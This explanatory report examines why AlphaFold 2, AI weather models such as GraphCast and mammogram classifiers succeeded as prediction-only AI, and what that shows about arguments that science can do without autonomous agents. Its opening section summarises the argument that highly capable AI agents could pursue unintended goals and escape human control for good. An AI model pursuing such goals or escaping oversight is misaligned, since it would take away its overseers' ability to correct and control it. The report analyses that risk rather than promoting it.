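# Why protein folding, weather and medical imaging suited prediction-only AI, and what they show about autonomy in science

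## What is prediction-only AI, and what argument rests on its successes?

Prediction-only AI takes an input, returns an estimate and does nothing further. The best-known scientific example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Other programs forecast the weather from past records, or estimate from a medical scan whether a patient has a disease. Researchers also call such systems non-agentic, to distinguish them from agents, which receive a goal and then choose and carry out a series of steps towards it, using what they learn on the way.

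The distinction matters in a dispute about risk. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that very capable agents could pursue goals nobody intended and escape human control for good. The group, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants developers to build a non-agentic system instead, called Scientist AI, which would explain data and answer questions with probabilities. The obvious worry is that science would lose a great deal by giving up agents. AlphaFold is the natural reply, though its strength depends on what it is meant to prove.

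### A scan reader and a robot chemist

Suppose a hospital has a few thousand old mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, and knows from later tests which patients had cancer. Each recorded answer is called a label. A developer adjusts a model until its estimates match the labels as closely as possible. Fitting a model to examples with known answers is called supervised learning. The finished program takes a new mammogram and estimates the probability of cancer, for example as 0.3. A radiologist, not the program, decides whether to call the patient back or order a biopsy.

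To judge the program, people need a metric, an agreed number for how good a prediction is, and a poor choice of metric can be badly misleading. Suppose 10 of 1,000 test patients have cancer. A program that flags 8 of the 10, and wrongly flags 50 of the 990 healthy patients, is right about 948 patients. A program that never flags anybody is right about 990, so it scores higher on accuracy even though it finds no cancers. A sensible comparison therefore needs at least two numbers, the share of cancers caught (80% against zero) and the share of healthy patients left alone (95% against 100%).

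A different program might control a laboratory robot, with the goal of finding a compound that kills a certain bacterium. It picks a compound, has the robot test it, and uses the result to pick the next one, for as many rounds as the budget allows. It may contain a predictor much like the mammogram program, one that estimates each compound's chance of working. The loop around that predictor makes the whole program an agent, because each estimate leads to an action and each action's result changes the next estimate.

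Autonomy is the degree to which a system, rather than a person, chooses its next steps. A robot chemist has little autonomy if a person approves every compound before the robot touches it, and a lot if it works alone for a month before the person returns to read the results.

### Where the line blurs

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and divide it into three pillars. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome, awake but paralysed, has none. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, and a predictor can be less neutral between outcomes than it looks.

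Their example is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, as the mammogram program does. Developers commonly train classifiers on log likelihood, which scores each estimate by the logarithm of the probability the program gave to the correct answer. If 3 in 10 of a group of similar-looking images show cancer, and the program gives each image a probability p of cancer, its average score is 0.3 log p + 0.7 log(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.3, the true share, so the training pushes the program only towards accurate estimates.

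A developer who fears missed cancers might count every cancer case twice. For a scan with a 0.3 chance of cancer, the expected score for an estimate p becomes 0.6 log p + 0.7 log(1 − p), which peaks at 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. The program now overstates the risk by design. Bengio and colleagues hold that a classifier with doubled weight on one class has a preference, while one trained on plain log likelihood has none. This seems right but incomplete, because the preference belongs to the developer and the program cannot act on it. The program still only maps an image to an estimate, so it remains prediction-only.

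A more puzzling passage in the same paper lists medical diagnostics, together with self-driving cars, among narrow systems that are "often agentic in their domains". Taken literally, this would make one of the standard examples of prediction-only AI agentic. But the illustration that follows, a car that decides how to steer, fits driving far better than reading scans. An earlier passage mentions medical applications as ordinary narrow AI and uses driving as the agentic case.

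Diagnostic systems can be either predictors or agents. A system that returns a probability is a predictor, while one that orders a second scan, takes in the result and books the surgery is an agent. A hospital could build either around the same trained model. The same is true of language models. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model trained only to continue human text is not goal-directed, yet a user can write a goal into its input, connect its output to actions, and run it as an agent. So "prediction-only" describes how people have set up a system, not a permanent property of the model inside it.

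### Some, most or none

People who say that science can do without autonomous AI may mean that some valuable science doesn't need it, that most of it doesn't, or that no science does. These claims require very different evidence.

One good example is enough to show that some valuable science doesn't need autonomous AI, and AlphaFold is one. Bengio and colleagues make this modest and seemingly uncontroversial claim when they write that progress in fields such as biology "does not necessarily require agentic AI" and cite the 2021 paper that described AlphaFold.

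But a little further on they observe that most investigations stay within one domain, so specialised networks "might be sufficient (for now)", or could at least assist human researchers. That is roughly the claim about most of science, though hedged. In their summary they also promise a method "obviating the need for reinforcement learning agents in scientific discovery", where reinforcement learning means training a system by rewarding it for reaching goals. This comes close to saying that no science needs agents.

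AlphaFold's celebrated success supports the paper's weakest claim. It does not support that last claim, which is the strongest, and the paper does not use it as evidence there. For that claim, the paper offers a design in which Scientist AI would also propose informative experiments for people to perform. In early 2025 this design was a research plan, and the paper cautions that researchers had tried the underlying inference methods only on theories short enough for fairly small networks to write out.

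The main proponent of the claim about most of science is the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, first posted in 2023 and revised in March 2025, calls on governments to prevent the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Aguirre defines as AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre writes that "Tool AI", systems that stay under human control, can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants, without AGI". Aguirre has continued to make this case, including in a May 2026 podcast, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*.

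This claim is about AGI rather than autonomy. The systems that worry Aguirre least include an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Both choose a series of moves towards a goal, so both are agents in the ordinary sense. The robot chemist would probably count as a tool too, if its makers could guarantee limits on what it does. So Aguirre could be right even if much of science turned out to need narrow agents.

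AlphaFold plays almost no part in Aguirre's reasoning. It appears in a footnote as an example of how little computation a superhuman narrow system can require, about a hundred-thousandth of what GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, used. Aguirre argues instead that "to do better nuclear physics, we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist", because the world already has nuclear physicists and good tools will make them more productive. Aguirre grants that cures for all diseases will take longer this way and calls the delay "a real cost", but thinks it is worth accepting, since humanity can still build AGI later if someone finds a safe method.

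Mohammad Hosseini, an assistant professor of preventive medicine at Northwestern University, gives the most direct denial that science needs autonomous AI. In *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) asks whether science needs tools that design their own workflows and answers "I don't think so!" Taken literally, this answer applies to every science.

Hosseini's reasons, however, mostly concern how research is checked, credited and reported, rather than whether people could make the same discoveries without such tools. In the op-ed, which Newsday also carried, Hosseini objects that autonomous tools produce results that people find difficult to evaluate, attribute or trust. Hosseini adds that estimates of savings tend to leave out the people who must check the work, and that reports of the findings would focus on outcomes because nobody could say much about the process. Hosseini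 would rather have AI check and strengthen research that humans have done. The one objection that bears directly on discovery is that these tools produce masses of low-quality or irrelevant material for people to sort, but the op-ed gives no figures for it. Hosseini mentions AlphaFold only as a turning point after which AI took over more and more complex tasks, and the argument doesn't depend on AlphaFold's success.

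Hosseini closes by preferring a "slower, human-centered model of science", and Aguirre agrees that science without autonomous AI would be slower. The word "need" tends to hide this delay. Given unlimited time, people with good predictors could carry out by hand almost any series of steps that an agent would take, so the claim that no science needs autonomous AI is nearly true by definition if time doesn't matter. With a limited time or budget, the question is how much later the result would arrive, and whether it would arrive before the money ran out. Neither author estimates the delay.

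### Javorsky's different target

The physician Emilia Javorsky, who directs a programme at Aguirre's institute, makes a different argument that is easily grouped with the others. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) disputes the promise that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain, will cure the disease. Javorsky argues that a lack of intelligence is not what holds cancer research back. By some estimates medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and 73 days by 2020, while annual drug approvals in the United States stayed roughly flat. Five-year survival for oesophageal cancer was about 20% when Javorsky's father fell ill in 2011 and is 21.9% now.

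The doubling figures are weak evidence, because the number of publications doesn't measure understanding, and superintelligence enthusiasts are promising a mind that could make sense of all those publications. The examples of specific obstacles are more persuasive. Researchers found the antibiotic halicin with AI and validated it in 2020, but Javorsky reports that patients still cannot get it because antibiotics make too little money. Neither a better predictor nor an agent would have solved that problem.

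The essay says AlphaFold "succeeded by focusing on one well-defined challenge", which is a point in favour of narrow systems over general ones. Javorsky gives a similar example from medicine in *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the large technology companies. Javorsky explains that AI detects breast cancer well because radiologists have sorted many good images by whether they show cancer. Other examples are programs trained on compounds with known effects to predict whether a new drug will be toxic, and programs that help surgeons judge whether they have removed a whole tumour.

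This evidence supports the claim that some valuable science needs no autonomous AI. It does not settle whether most science needs it, and may even strengthen the case for autonomy. If cancer research is short of data, one conceivable remedy is an AI agent that runs experiments and collects data around the clock. Javorsky would presumably reply that the scarcest data come from patients and that no clinical trial can run faster than the disease itself, a limit that applies equally to agents and predictors.

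### Where the three cases come from

None of these authors bases the argument on protein structure, weather forecasting and medical imaging together. All four discuss AlphaFold, but only Bengio and colleagues use it as evidence that science can do without agents. The medical imaging example comes mainly from Javorsky's discussion of mammograms. None of their arguments depends on weather forecasting, but this report includes it as a third celebrated success of the same kind, in a science with quite different data and methods.

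The trio is therefore a composite, and in one way stronger evidence than any single author has offered, because three successes in unrelated fields are harder to attribute to luck than one. But it could support a claim about most of science only if the three problems resemble most scientific problems. People remember these three because prediction worked on them, so selection bias is a concern. Whether they are typical depends on what made each one suited to prediction.

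## What made protein structure predictable from sequence?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. Most chains fold into a definite shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen from the order of the amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which Bengio and colleagues cite, describes AlphaFold 2, the version that made the program famous.

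Predicting a protein's structure from its sequence makes sense only if the sequence determines the structure. In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded protein could regain its original shape unaided. He later asserted that each sequence has its own structure, which raised the question of whether anyone could predict the structure from the sequence alone (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024, *AlphaFold two years on*).

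In principle, a computer could start from the laws of physics and simulate the chain as it folds. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021), a review by researchers at Harvard and Columbia, puts the limit of such simulations at chains of about ten to 80 amino acids, and many proteins have several hundred. Trying shapes at random would take about 10^52 years for a chain of 100 amino acids, although real ones fold in milliseconds to seconds. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold 2 work and began in theoretical physics, explained the problem with simulation in a lecture reported in Mihai's *Folding Into Greatness* (2025). Simulators simplify the Schrödinger equation, fit the simplified version to a model of the forces between atoms, and then run that model forward in time. Each of these three steps is an approximation, so the result can't be expected to be exact.

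### Labels that cost billions of dollars

AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive founded in 1971. *PDB Statistics*, published by the archive's American data centre, RCSB PDB, lists 136,161 entries at the end of 2017 and 147,330 at the end of 2018. DeepMind trained on structures released by 30 April 2018, so it had roughly 140,000 entries to draw on, many of them near-duplicates.

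Most entries come from X-ray crystallography. Researchers produce a protein in quantity, get it to form a regular crystal, fire X-rays through the crystal, and adjust a model of the molecule until it fits the pattern of spots on the detector. Some small proteins now take only days or weeks, but Jumper and colleagues wrote that a structure usually takes months to years of effort. In the lecture, Jumper recalled a paper in which the first crystals took a year to appear.

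RCSB PDB (2016) estimated that repeating one entry would cost between $50,000 and more than $250,000. Even high-throughput projects spent about $70,000 per structure, according to *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB*. At the $100,000 average that RCSB PDB's *Impact* page assumes, redoing the 140,000 structures would cost about $14 billion. Training AlphaFold 2 cost far less, about $80,000 in 2026 cloud prices, according to Carlos Outeiral (2026) in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*. Outeiral, who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper for the journal, counts only processor time, but adding salaries would still leave the total far below the cost of the structures.

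Governments and charities paid for nearly all the experiments. The US government has also supported the archive continuously since 1971, as *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models* records. Crystallographers published guidelines for depositing structures in 1989, and most journals eventually made deposit a condition of publication. DeepMind could therefore download for free structures that would have cost billions to produce.

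The labels are also an imperfect record of what proteins look like. Wych, who simulates protein crystals, points out in *AlphaFold Has a Data Problem* that about 82.5% of the labels come from crystals, which researchers usually cool to about −175 °C, and that the fitted models miss the measured X-ray pattern by about 25% on average. Wych concludes that the models are "25% off", but that figure measures the misfit in the X-ray pattern, not in the positions of the atoms, so the models are better than the phrase suggests. Still, Jumper and colleagues describe AlphaFold as trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the archive, and a warm, crowded cell may contain something a little different.

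### A blind test every two years

Good labels don't guarantee honest testing. In the early 1990s several groups believed they were close to predicting structure, but some of their successes turned out to be "postdiction", predicting structures they already knew. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) describe in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* how a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland responded in 1994 with a contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP).

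CASP has run every two years since. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved or are about to solve but have not made public. They send out only the sequences. Teams typically have three weeks to return their predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing which team sent which.

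The main score is GDT_TS, the global distance test total score. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and compares the position of one carbon atom in each residue (an amino acid in a chain). It calculates the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their positions in the experimental structure, then averages the four percentages. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If a protein has 100 residues, of which 60 are within 1 Å, 80 within 2 Å, 90 within 4 Å and 98 within 8 Å, the score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 98) / 4 = 82.

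GDT_TS gives credit for the parts of a model that are right, whereas one badly misplaced loop can ruin a simpler measure, the average error in ångströms. Lupas and colleagues, who helped to assess the 2020 round, take a score of about 20 to mean a largely random model, 50 to mean the right overall fold, and anything above 80 to mean increasingly correct details. They put experimental accuracy at 95. The organisers set their threshold at 90, because experiments also have errors and a perfect score is very unlikely.

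In the first round, predictions for proteins without a known relative were essentially random. After the second, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Programs improved where they could copy the structure of a related protein, but then progress more or less stopped for over a decade. A clear metric and a fair test were evidently not enough to solve the problem, but they showed that the field was stuck, which earlier successes on already known structures had helped to hide.

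### What evolution recorded

The solution came from a second body of data, the sequences of proteins whose structures are unknown. Sequencing is cheap, and databases hold billions of protein sequences. Many belong to families, in which different species have different versions of a protein inherited from a common ancestor. Proteins in a family usually keep the same shape even when much of their sequence has changed. Researchers write the related sequences in rows, with matching positions lined up, in what is called a multiple sequence alignment.

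Now suppose that two positions far apart on the chain touch in the folded protein. One holds lysine (K), which carries a positive charge, and the other holds glutamate (E), which carries a negative one, so the two attract each other. If a mutation turns the K into an E, two negative charges meet and the protein may become unstable. A second mutation that turns the partner into a K repairs the damage. Over hundreds of millions of years the two positions tend to change together, and biologists call this coevolution. A toy alignment of four species makes the pattern visible:

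| Species | Position 12 | Position 47 | Position 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | K | E | K |
| B | E | K | K |
| C | K | E | E |
| D | E | K | E |

Positions 12 and 47 always change together, while position 80 varies independently of both. Mutual information measures how strongly two positions vary together. It is the sum, over all pairs of letters a and b, of p(a,b) × log₂[p(a,b) / (p(a) × p(b))], where p(a,b) is the share of species with a at the first position and b at the second, p(a) is the share with a at the first, and p(b) is the share with b at the second.

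At positions 12 and 47, K appears with E in half the species and E with K in the other half, and no other pair occurs. Each letter has a share of 1/2 at each position, so each of the two pairs contributes 1/2 × log₂[(1/2) / (1/4)] = 1/2. The total is 1 bit, so one letter fully determines the other. At positions 12 and 80, all four pairs occur, each in a quarter of the species. Each pair contributes 1/4 × log₂[(1/4) / (1/4)] = 0, so the total is 0. A program that finds high mutual information between two positions can predict that they touch, and enough of these predictions determine the fold.

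In practice, the analysis needs far more than four species, because positions in a small sample often match by chance. It also misses some real contacts, because two touching positions that never change in any species have zero mutual information.

The idea of predicting contacts from correlated mutations goes back to 1994, but it worked badly for many years, mainly because of indirect correlations. Suppose positions X and Y touch, Y and Z touch, and X and Z are too far apart to touch. Each position has K (positive) or E (negative) equally often, and each touching pair has opposite charges in 90% of species. X and Z then have the same charge in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of species because both follow Y, and their mutual information is 0.32 bits. A pair that touches but is under a weaker constraint might have opposite charges in 75% of species, which gives only 0.19 bits. A program that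 ranks pairs by mutual information would therefore put the false contact above the true one.

From around 2010 researchers dealt with this by considering all the pairs at once. Direct coupling analysis fits a single formula to the whole alignment, with the probability of a sequence proportional to exp(Σ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)). The term h describes which amino acids a position favours by itself, and J describes how strongly two positions depend on each other after accounting for all the rest. In the example, the couplings between X and Y and between Y and Z already explain why X and Z agree, so the fitted J between X and Z is zero.

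These methods needed a large family for each protein and produced only a rough list of contacts. From 2017, neural networks did better, estimating distances between residues even for proteins with few relatives. On the hardest CASP proteins, those with no detectable relative of known structure, the best median score rose from about 40 in 2016 to 58.9 in 2018, when DeepMind entered its first AlphaFold.

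### From alignment to atoms

The first AlphaFold still predicted distances, and a separate procedure built a shape from them. AlphaFold 2 uses one network, trained as a whole, to go from the alignment to the final coordinates.

The software first searches sequence databases for relatives of the protein and aligns them. One of these, the public Big Fantastic Database, groups 2.2 billion sequences into about 66 million families. The software also fetches a few known structures of related proteins, if any exist.

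The alignment then goes into the network's Evoformer, which keeps two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the protein. The other has an entry for every pair of positions and holds the network's current estimate of how the two relate in space. The tables update each other through 48 successive blocks. Patterns in the alignment suggest which residues are close, and the estimated geometry in turn affects which patterns the network gives weight to. During training, DeepMind hid random parts of the alignment and had the network fill them in, which pushed it to learn dependencies between positions without being programmed to compute mutual information or couplings.

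The pair table must also describe a structure that can exist in three dimensions. If residue 5 is close to residue 40, and residue 40 is close to residue 90, then 5 and 90 cannot be far apart. The Evoformer therefore treats sets of three residues as triangles and uses the entries for two sides to correct the entry for the third.

Next, the structure module turns the tables into a shape. It treats each residue as a small rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them in several rounds. It then sets the angles of the side chains, the parts of the residues that stick out from the backbone.

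The network then feeds its own output back in and repeats the whole calculation, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. In their analysis, four passes through 48 blocks gave 192 intermediate structures, and the predictions for most proteins improved steadily. AlphaFold 2 remains a predictor in the sense used here because the loop gathers no new evidence and does nothing outside the computer, though it looks a little like an agent working on a problem.

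Training compares predicted atom positions with those in the Protein Data Bank and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. This was enough for high accuracy, but DeepMind improved it further by also training on the network's own predictions. A first trained network predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences that had no known structure, and the team kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from this set and 25% from the Protein Data Bank. The new network was given only part of each alignment, so it had to learn to predict the same structure from less evidence. This method seems circular, and it can't correct errors that the first network makes confidently, but it lets a model with few labels learn from abundant unlabelled sequences.

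Finally, the program gives every residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the local distances around that residue would match an experiment. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the score had a correlation of 0.76 with the real accuracy, and a chain with a predicted score of 90 had an actual score of about 89 on average. Users can therefore see which parts of a prediction to trust before anybody runs an experiment.

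### The 2020 contest

In CASP's fourteenth round, 97 research groups tested 215 methods. Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Across all atoms, AlphaFold 2's error was 1.5 Å and the next best method's was 3.5 Å. These figures leave out the worst 5% of residues in each protein. With all residues included, the Harvard and Columbia review gives a backbone error below 1.6 Å for half the cases.

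The median GDT_TS was 92.4 overall and 87 for the hardest group. In the organisers' overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) report that the predictions were competitive with experiment for about two-thirds of the 96 targets, and that any other team scored higher on only four.

Some assessors were suspicious, and one of them, Nick Grishin, remarked that the team, still anonymous at that point, was either close to solving the problem or had somehow cheated. Lupas's group had X-ray data for a protein from a heat-loving microbe but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure, so there was no known answer to look up. They solved it readily with AlphaFold 2's model as a starting point.

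The result held outside the contest. On 3,144 chains that were newer than the training data and had no close match in it, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å, again leaving out the worst 5% of residues. AlphaFold 2 did badly on five CASP targets, scoring below 70. Three were parts of larger complexes, where neighbouring proteins help to determine the shape, and the organisers had not told the teams about the neighbours. The other two had reference structures from nuclear magnetic resonance, which measures proteins in solution. For one of those two, the best computed structure fitted the raw measurements better than the published experimental structure did. At this level of accuracy, errors in the reference structures contribute to the measured error.

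### How far does fixed physics explain it?

Part of the explanation is that the physics of proteins is fixed. The forces between atoms do not change over time, so a structure solved in 1990 is still a valid example, and a model that fits old cases should fit new ones. The accuracy of predictions on later structures supports this. Protein structure prediction therefore faces little of the distribution shift (a difference between training cases and later ones) that comes from a changing world.

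But the phrase also suggests that AlphaFold 2 succeeded by learning the physics, and the evidence for that is mixed. In 2008 CASP's organisers added a category for refining rough models, on the theory that statistical methods would stop improving before they reached full accuracy and that only a detailed treatment of the forces between atoms could get there. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that this assumption was wrong, since no refined model came near the accuracy that AlphaFold 2 achieved directly.

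Outeiral argues that the model has largely learned "protein genealogy". Because living things descend from common ancestors, a new protein usually has relatives in the training data, and Outeiral thinks the model often predicts its shape from them without modelling the forces involved. A program that computed shapes from physical forces would not need relatives, so the strongest support for this view comes from DeepMind's own tests. Accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and sequences beyond about 100 bring only small gains.

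Designed proteins are the main evidence on the other side. Biochemists can invent a sequence that no organism has carried, so it has no related sequences to align and no coevolution to detect. The Harvard and Columbia review predicted in 2021 that AlphaFold 2 might fail on such proteins, but it became a standard tool for checking them. Designers generate many candidates, use the program to predict whether each sequence would fold into the intended shape, and discard most of the failures before any laboratory work. Outeiral reports that the success rate of designed proteins rose about tenfold within months.

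Outeiral reconciles the two by splitting the task into a search for roughly the right fold and a judgement of which precise shape is most stable. Coevolution guides the search. For the judgement, the structure module behaves like a learned estimate of energy, better than earlier handmade formulas. Outeiral cites work by James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov as evidence that AlphaFold 2 has learned something about the energies involved. Designers choose tidy, idealised shapes, so their proteins need little searching and the judgement is enough. Jumper and colleagues had similarly suggested that the alignment serves to find the coarse structure early on and matters much less for refining it.

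This account fits both sets of facts, though the designed proteins are a weaker test of physical knowledge than they appear. In competitions to design proteins that bind a given target, the strongest predictor of success seems to have been similarity to structures already in the Protein Data Bank. So the program may evaluate designs well partly because they resemble its training data. Most plausibly, AlphaFold 2 learned enough physics to recognise a good fold, but for most natural proteins it still depends on evolutionary records to find one among the possibilities.

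Fixed physics cannot explain why this problem was different, because the same physics governs problems that AlphaFold 2 did not solve. One is how a drug molecule binds to a protein, which has no evolutionary record and which the successor, AlphaFold 3, predicts much less reliably. Another is the order in which a chain folds. Outeiral tried to build a benchmark for these folding pathways and found very few experimental examples, and the order left no trace in the sequences that a model could learn from. AlphaFold 2 predicts the chain's final structure, for which there were 140,000 labels and billions of related sequences, but the path to that structure remains largely unpredicted.

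## What made the weather predictable from past records?

Simulating the physics step by step was never practical for whole proteins, but it has worked for the weather for decades. In numerical weather prediction, a computer starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state and applies the equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate the next state. The leading practitioner is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation whose main single forecast, HRES, covers the next ten days. AI developers therefore had to beat a much stronger existing method than AlphaFold's makers did. They could also train their models on that method's output, because ECMWF had used its physics model to reconstruct decades of past weather.

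### Reconstructing the past

A program that learns weather from examples needs complete snapshots of the atmosphere, which nobody has ever measured. Weather stations are dense in some countries, rare in others and almost absent from the open ocean. Reanalysis fills the gaps by combining old observations with a physics model. GraphCast, the early AI model described below, and most competing models learned from ERA5, a reanalysis by ECMWF.

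The software runs the physics model forward from its previous estimate to get a short forecast, then corrects that forecast with the observations. Suppose the forecast for one place is 12 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, while a thermometer there reads 15 °C with a typical error of 2 °C. The best estimate weights each value by one over the square of its typical error, so the weights are 1 and 0.25 and the estimate is (12 × 1 + 15 × 0.25) / 1.25 = 12.6 °C. ECMWF's software solves a much larger version of this problem for the whole globe, and the physics model determines how a correction in one place should change the values elsewhere.

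*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes how ERA5 takes in observations in 12-hour windows and produces hourly states on a grid with points about 31 km apart. ECMWF used the same 2016 version of its physics model for every year, so software upgrades don't show up as changes in the weather. The resulting labels combine measurements with the physics model's calculations, and they depend mostly on the model where observations were scarce.

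### Six hours at a time

Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network trained on such an archive, takes two snapshots of the weather, one current and one from six hours earlier, and predicts the snapshot six hours ahead (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022, *GraphCast*). Each snapshot has 721 × 1,440 grid points with 227 quantities at each, such as temperature and wind at different heights, which makes about 236 million numbers. The training label is the next snapshot in ERA5, so nobody had to annotate the data.

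To forecast further ahead, GraphCast uses its own prediction as input and predicts the next six hours. Forty such steps make a ten-day forecast. Because small errors grow with each step, the developers trained the network first on single steps and then on longer sequences, up to 12 steps or three days. GraphCast is still a predictor, since it receives no new data from the outside world after the first step.

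The training data covered 1979 to 2017. Four snapshots a day for 39 years gives about 57,000 examples, fewer than half the number of structures available to AlphaFold 2. The snapshots are also far from independent, because the weather at noon is mostly the weather at six that morning, slightly moved. If only snapshots ten days apart count as separate examples, about 1,400 remain, which looks like far too few to train a network with 36.7 million adjustable parameters.

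The weather was probably predictable from past records because each snapshot contains many examples. Air obeys the same laws everywhere, and GraphCast applies the same learned functions at every point on the globe, so training on a storm over the Pacific also helps it predict storms over the Atlantic. Predicting a single six-hour step is also fairly easy. Even a 200 km/h jet stream carries air only 1,200 km in that time, so the next state of a place depends mostly on its surroundings. The network has to predict only the change from the latest snapshot.

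### Scoring a forecast

Meteorologists had agreed on metrics long before AI arrived. Suppose four cities all have a normal temperature of 10 °C for the date:

| | City A | City B | City C | City D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast (°C) | 13 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Actual (°C) | 14 | 8 | 11 | 7 |

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error. Every forecast here is off by 1 °C, so the RMSE is 1 °C. Always predicting the normal 10 °C would give an RMSE of √(30/4), or about 2.7 °C.

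The anomaly correlation coefficient measures whether the forecast puts the departures from normal in the right places. The forecast departures are +3, −1, +2 and −2, and the actual ones are +4, −2, +1 and −3. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 22. Dividing that by √(18 × 30), the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, gives 0.95. A perfect match between the patterns scores 1.

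Both metrics suit a single forecast. But small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so forecasters also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. The usual metric for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the average distance between the members and the actual value, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. If three members predict 20, 22 and 24 °C and the actual temperature is 23 °C, the score is 1.67 − 1.33 = 0.33, and lower is better. For a single forecast, the second term disappears and the score is the absolute error. Over many days, a forecaster gets the best average CRPS by giving the true probabilities, just as a mammogram classifier does with log likelihood.

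Models trained on squared error produce blurred forecasts that understate extremes. If a storm is equally likely to bring winds of 20 km/h or 100 km/h to a town, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 60 km/h, a speed that will not occur in either case.

Researchers never have to wait longer than the forecast period to learn whether a weather forecast was right. Weather agencies observe the atmosphere every day for their own purposes, so checking a forecast needs no new experiment. Lam and colleagues could test GraphCast on about 730 start times from 2018 alone, whereas the 2020 protein contest had 96 targets.

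### From GraphCast to the 2026 hurricane season

GraphCast was tested on weather from 2018, which was not in its training data, and had a lower RMSE than HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of quantity, height and time ahead. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere. Because blurring a forecast can lower its RMSE, Lam and colleagues also compared the two after blurring each by whatever amount most improved its scores, and GraphCast still won on 88% of the comparisons. It also beat Pangu-Weather, a Chinese AI model, on 99.2% of the 252 targets that Pangu-Weather's developers had published. FuXi, another Chinese model, followed in 2023.

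Those results are now out of date, because developers now train ensembles on CRPS or similar objectives. Alet and colleagues tested one of these, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, on the weather of 2023. It beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 99.2% of comparisons up to 15 days ahead. On average, its forecasts were as accurate as ECMWF forecasts with about 26 hours less lead time.

ECMWF now runs its own AI model, AIFS, which predicts the paths of tropical cyclones well but makes the storms much too weak. This is partly because its grid points, about 30 km apart, can't capture the narrow ring of strongest wind around a cyclone's centre. Training on long chains of steps seems to make the problem worse. In ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, a version trained without the long chains kept most of the accuracy on storm paths and predicted wind strength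 better than the physics model beyond 36 hours. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction applied after the forecast. In tests on 2025 storms, it cut AIFS's intensity error by a factor of three, according to Lowry (2026) in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, but it doesn't yet work on the ensemble.

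Google DeepMind dealt with the same problem by finding better labels. Meteorological agencies keep expert records of nearly 5,000 past cyclones that give each storm's position, peak wind and size. These records take up about 10 megabytes, compared with about 20 terabytes of atmospheric data. The developers turned each record into maps on the model's grid, one marking the storm's centre and others giving its wind speed and size, and trained the network to predict these maps together with the weather.

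In tests on the storms of 2023 and 2024, the DeepMind model's average error in position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. At three days, its error in peak wind was 3.75 knots smaller than that of HAFS, a specialised American model that simulates storms on a much finer grid. Alet and colleagues estimate that each gain equals about a decade of normal progress. The result suggests that the coarse data already held much of the information needed to forecast intensity, although meteorologists had generally thought that good intensity forecasts needed a fine grid. It also suggests that earlier AI models had lacked the right answers to learn from.

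Rapid intensification, a rise in a storm's peak wind of at least 30 knots within 24 hours, remains difficult to forecast. The usual metric divides correct forecasts by the sum of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. The new model scored 0.5, up from just under 0.3, so misses and false alarms together are still as common as correct forecasts.

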